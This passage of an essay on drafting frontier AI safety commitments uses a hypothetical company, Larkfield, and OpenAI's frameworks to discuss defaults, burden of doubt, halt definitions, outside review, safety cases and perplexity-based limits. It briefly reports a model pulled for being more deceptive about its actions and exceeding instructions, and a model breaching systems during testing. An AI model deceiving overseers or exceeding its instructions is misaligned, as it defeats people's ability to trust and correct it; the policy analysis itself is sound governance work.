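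Marking a list as incomplete doesn't tell readers what else belongs on it, though. The search for "unknown unknowns" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* didn't settle what would happen to a model while OpenAI was deciding about a new danger. A default can fill that gap:

> If we have good reason to think a model could cause serious harm in a way this pledge doesn't describe, we will treat the model as covered until we have assessed the danger and published our decision.

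Under this default, a commitment's silence about a capability blocks release instead of allowing it. Larkfield would have to hold back the model that cons bank clerks until it had published a decision about fraud. The ABM Treaty included a promise to discuss future systems but had no such default.

How well the default works depends on what counts as "good reason". A frontier model has thousands of abilities, and someone will always be able to imagine a catastrophe that starts with one of them. Larkfield could therefore require evidence, such as a result from its own tests or a written report from a qualified outsider, and give itself 60 days to answer. The default also can't help with an ability that nobody notices.

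### Who bears the doubt

Companies often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a pledge should state what they will do in that case. OpenAI has sometimes assumed the worst, but it doesn't promise to do so again. Larkfield could make it a rule:

> We will treat a model as meeting the trigger unless we have ruled that out using tests and pass marks that we published before running the tests.

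OpenAI already uses a rule like this on a much smaller scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors watch its strongest models during training and during tests that involve tools. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Staff therefore know in advance that unresolved doubt should lead to a pause, and nobody has to argue for one during an incident.

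A pause of a few hours costs a company little, but doubt about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold may last a year, as Anthropic found with its biology trials. A company that had to stop selling its best model for that long would probably stop publishing safety pledges. A rule for handling such doubt therefore works best if it requires only a modest step at first.

### Halt, development and deployment

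Many of the disputed words in AI policies are ordinary verbs and nouns that nobody defined. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning an AI system, and applying safeguards to it. This is a reasonable definition for a research paper, but a company that promised to "halt development" in this sense would have to stop building safeguards too. So "halt" needs a definition of its own:

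> "Halt" means we stop all training that could make the model, or a successor built from it, more capable. We may still test the model and train it to refuse harmful requests, on computers that meet our published security standard. We will announce when each halt begins and ends, and list the training we continued.

With such a definition, outsiders could have judged whether OpenAI's partial pause over Astra was a halt. Companies could still abuse the definition. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may make it both safer and more capable, and a company under pressure will be tempted to call that safety work. The published list at least lets other people check. The word "training" may also become too narrow over time. If Larkfield gave an old model a much better memory, the model would become more capable without any training.

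The same research paper defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users "or applying it to certain real-world tasks". The quoted words would cover the copies working inside Larkfield. A drafter could also attach a separate duty to each stage that OpenAI now distinguishes: research, internal deployment and external deployment. That would show whether a safeguard must be ready before staff use a model or only before customers do. The research stage needs a duty too, because a model can do damage during it, as one did at Hugging Face.

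### What counts as one model

A threshold should also identify the thing the company will test. "A model" may mean the trained network alone, the network with its tools and memory, or a team of agents that share out the work. For Larkfield, a definition could cover them all:

> "Model" includes any combination of models, copies, tools and memory that we use, or that our customers could reasonably put together.

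A commitment that covers every combination of systems stops a company from splitting a dangerous system into parts that each pass the test. It also requires far more testing than anyone can do, because the number of possible combinations is practically unlimited. Larkfield would need to test the strongest set-up it knows of, publish how many copies and how much computing time it allowed, and test again when somebody finds a stronger one. A customer may find one first, so Larkfield could keep its commitment and still be wrong about whether the system is dangerous.

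### An outside interpreter and published answers

Somebody at the company has to act on a pledge at once, but an outsider can review that reading afterwards. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media since 2020. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a separate trust, makes binding decisions about individual posts and gives advice on Meta's general rules. An AI company could likewise let a panel decide what its words mean in a particular case, while keeping the power to change them openly:

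> Anyone may ask the panel whether this pledge covers a model. The panel will publish its answer within 30 days. We will follow the answer unless we amend the pledge.

A panel like this would need to see confidential evidence, and OpenAI's agreement with four outside assessors shows how that could work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people at the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. These assessors examine facts about models and don't rule on what OpenAI promised.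 Mowshowitz complains that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

Questions about a pledge often start inside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its employees a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations of its policy. Sending unresolved inquiries to a panel would be a small further step. But panels are slow, and a company that dislikes a ruling can amend the policy to avoid it, so the panel's main power is to make the company do so publicly.

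A company can also answer some questions before anyone asks them. Larkfield might print these beneath its pledge:

> A model that needs a person to choose between two routes has met the trigger, as has a model that tricks an employee into revealing a password and then logs in. A model that explains a published flaw to a student has not met the trigger.

Examples help most when they fall close to a tier's boundary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives examples for its risk tiers, but those for the highest cyber tier mostly restate the definition. The biology examples are more useful because they fall on both sides of a boundary. A model that fixes common laboratory failures and gives step-by-step instructions can still be in the lowest tier, while the middle tier requires help similar to direct conversations with an expert. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes one threshold for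 AI self-improvement unusually concrete. A model is Critical if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI adds that this might mean four weeks, which implies that the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

Writing such cases takes a few afternoons, and the drafters should probably argue about them before a product depends on the answer. Readers may treat the printed cases as the whole rule, so Larkfield should also mark them as examples.

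### Changing the text

A pledge that its author can rewrite overnight needs a rule about rewriting:

> We will publish any change that weakens this pledge 30 days before it takes effect, with our reasons and a marked-up copy. The change will not apply to any model that has already met the trigger, or that we are treating as if it had. We can change this paragraph only in the same way.

Advance notice of a change gives critics time to object while the old text is still in force. A marked-up copy, or redline, stops a company from hiding a large change among small ones. Anthropic publishes redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, but its page lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark nearly everything as changed, so a table showing what happened to each old duty would help readers more.

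Keeping a pledge in force for models already past the trigger removes the strongest temptation to weaken it. Together with the rule on doubt, this rule would still have required Anthropic to write a safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 after the company dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. In practice, though, a company may end up applying three versions of its policy to three models. The rule also doesn't stop a company that sees the trigger coming from amending the pledge 31 days early.

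### Safety cases before training

The techniques above improve commitments that start from a danger. In autumn 2026 OpenAI proposed two ideas with a different starting point. One is the safety case, a method used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An ordinary threshold lets a company go ahead unless it finds a danger, whereas a safety case requires it to stop unless it can make this argument.

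OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team in charge of a run explains how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, to which the first team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If OpenAI later discovers something that might undermine the argument, such as a new security flaw, it must be ready to pause every affected run.

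This handles surprises better than a list does, because the company can't cite the absence of a threshold as a reason to continue. For example, Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in the same week OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more deceptive about its own actions and more inclined to exceed its instructions. OpenAI did this even though its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either failing.

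OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new kinds of complexity emerge at each level of capability. It calls such cases an "aspirational north star", and its guidelines describe best practice rather than make a pledge. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz likes the plan but worries that it still relies on enumerating risks. If a team has to show that it has dealt with every danger it can think of, it will again miss the dangers nobody thought of. The dissent is the best protection against this, provided that its author has the time and standing to raise unwelcome objections.

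### Limits on general capability

The other proposal is meant to avoid naming dangers. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to set shared safety standards. Eight days later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and developers could relax those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

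Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, so lower is better and a perfect predictor would score 0. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw transformative abilities appear in mathematics and cybersecurity at scores below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.7 would mean 50%.

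A limit at 0.7 would appeal to drafters because it would cover abilities that nobody has named. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, and admits that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. No list of capabilities could include them, and a default for unlisted capabilities would work only after somebody had noticed one.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Companies train and test their models on different text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its score. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Near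 that floor, small improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would become more dangerous to cross.

Ignoring later training is the most serious of these weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time its models went from answering questions to carrying out long tasks alone. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed nearly all of this change. The problem of comparing scores seems easier to fix. Developers could agree on a secret test text and measure predictions per character instead of per token, so that scores wouldn't depend on how each company divides text into tokens.

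Readers would also have to interpret the proposal. Altman and Brockman accept that applying the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", and Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code.

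A general measure of capability is a poor substitute for naming specific dangers, but it works well as a signal that closer testing is needed. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, puts a general capability threshold ahead of its thresholds for particular hazards. A developer starts with preliminary tests that require few resources and doesn't need the more intensive ones until its models are capable enough to justify them.

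### Larkfield's pledge, rewritten

With the techniques above, Larkfield's one-sentence pledge might become:

> (1) If a model can break into a well-defended computer network, alone or with help that an unskilled person could give, we will not release it or use it in our own work until we have safeguards against the break-ins it could cause. (2) "Model" includes any combination of models, copies, tools and memory that we use or that our customers could reasonably put together, and "release" includes lending a model to a partner. (3) If we have good reason to think a model could cause serious harm in some other way, we will hold it back until we have published a rule for that danger. (4) If tests we published beforehand do not rule out that a model meets the condition in (1), we will treat it as meeting it. (5) An outside panel will settle what these words mean. We will give 30 days' notice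 before weakening them, and no such change will apply to a model that has already met the condition in (1).

The model that needs one hint per attack now meets the trigger, because an unskilled person can give that hint by choosing between two routes. If a model needs a hint that only a second-year computing student could give, Larkfield and its critics will still argue about whether that student counts as "unskilled", but the argument will at least be about who could use the model to commit a crime, which is what the pledge is meant to address.

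The con artist falls under paragraph 3, so Larkfield can't sell it before publishing a rule. The rule might limit the number of calls each customer can make and require that the banks be warned, but it isn't guaranteed to be good.

Paragraph 1 covers the copies working in Larkfield's own network, and paragraph 2 covers the model that needs a customer's tools. But neither covers a model that breaks out while Larkfield is still testing it, since testing isn't release and arguably isn't "our own work", so the redraft would not have covered the Hugging Face breach. Larkfield should add that it will train and test such models only on computers with no route to anyone else's network, which is close to what OpenAI now considers the responsible approach to training.

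The pair of models that can break in only by working together counts as one model under paragraph 2. The paragraph also covers the model with moderate hacking skill that can work unattended for a week, but Larkfield will discover what that model can do only if it runs a week-long test.

### OpenAI's row, rewritten

OpenAI's High cybersecurity row needs fewer changes. This version follows the stricter reading and leaves the items on theft, misuse and public cyberdefence as they are:

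> The **trigger** is a system that automates whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice, even if a novice sometimes has to prompt it. "System" means a model with the best tools and the most effective team of agents that we know of. We treat a system as High if it meets this trigger or if we cannot rule out that it does. Our **duty** is to have safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard before more than 100 employees use the system or more than 1,000 copies of it run at once. This duty applies to every High system. We may meet the standard by showing, with tests we named in advance, that the system lacks long-range autonomy. The risks listed in this row are the **reasons** for the duty and do not limit it.

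If OpenAI wants the narrower duty, it can replace "This applies to every High system" with "This applies only to systems with long-range autonomy, which we presume unless our named tests show otherwise" and delete the last sentence of the duty and the paragraph on reasons. The numbers are only examples, but any number would be clearer than "large-scale".

A model that keeps asking its user whether to continue would no longer narrowly miss qualifying, because a novice can answer that question. A team of agents would count as one system, even if its members were different models. Like Larkfield's first draft, the row can miss a model in training, because no employees are using it and it may run in fewer than 1,000 copies. To close that gap, OpenAI would have to add a duty for any training or testing in which a High system can run code.

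No change to this row could make it cover dangers outside cybersecurity. A persuasive model, for example, still wouldn't meet any threshold, so drafters have to state the default for unlisted capabilities in the framework's general rules.

### Alarms that never stop ringing

Critics of broad triggers can point to California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people about roughly 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm, and a business that gives no warning has to prove that the exposure is too small to matter. A sign is cheaper than that proof, so signs appeared in car parks, hotels and restaurants, and most people stopped reading them. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about a chemical that forms when beans are roasted, but the state exempted coffee the next year.

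The redrafts above have the same features, including a broad trigger and a rule that puts the burden of doubt on the company. If half of Larkfield's models met paragraph 1 or paragraph 3, its staff would start writing the same two pages each time, and its managers would soon ask why they had a pledge. A company can repeal its own text far more easily than California can repeal a law. Anthropic cited the ambiguity of its thresholds as one reason for version 3.0.

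Graded duties answer much of this objection. Proposition 65 has a single duty, so a cup of coffee gets much the same sign as a drum of solvent. Larkfield could begin with a cheap duty and add others as the evidence gets stronger:

> If we have reason to suspect a danger, we will write an assessment within two weeks. If we cannot rule the danger out, we will monitor every use of the model and limit who has access. If we think the danger is likely, we will withhold release. If our tests confirm it and we have no adequate safeguards, we will halt development.

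A false alarm would then take up two weeks of somebody's time, and the rule on doubt would require monitoring and lose the company some customers, but not the whole product. Existing policies contain some of these graduated responses. OpenAI requires only better security at the High level for AI self-improvement, and explains that it needs to have made progress on larger investments before a model reaches Critical. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, and internal councils review the company's response plan when a model reaches one.

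Larkfield could also publish how often each step applies. If 19 out of 20 assessments find nothing, it would have a good case for raising the threshold for an assessment. A marked-up copy would show that it had not changed the later steps.

Even with graded steps, a company that reaches the last one still has to stop work on its best model, and may prefer to repeal the pledge. Drafters should therefore use broad wording for the early steps, where a mistake has minor consequences, and make the halt depend on a narrow trigger with published tests. The default for unlisted capabilities should likewise be an assessment and a short delay, never an immediate halt.
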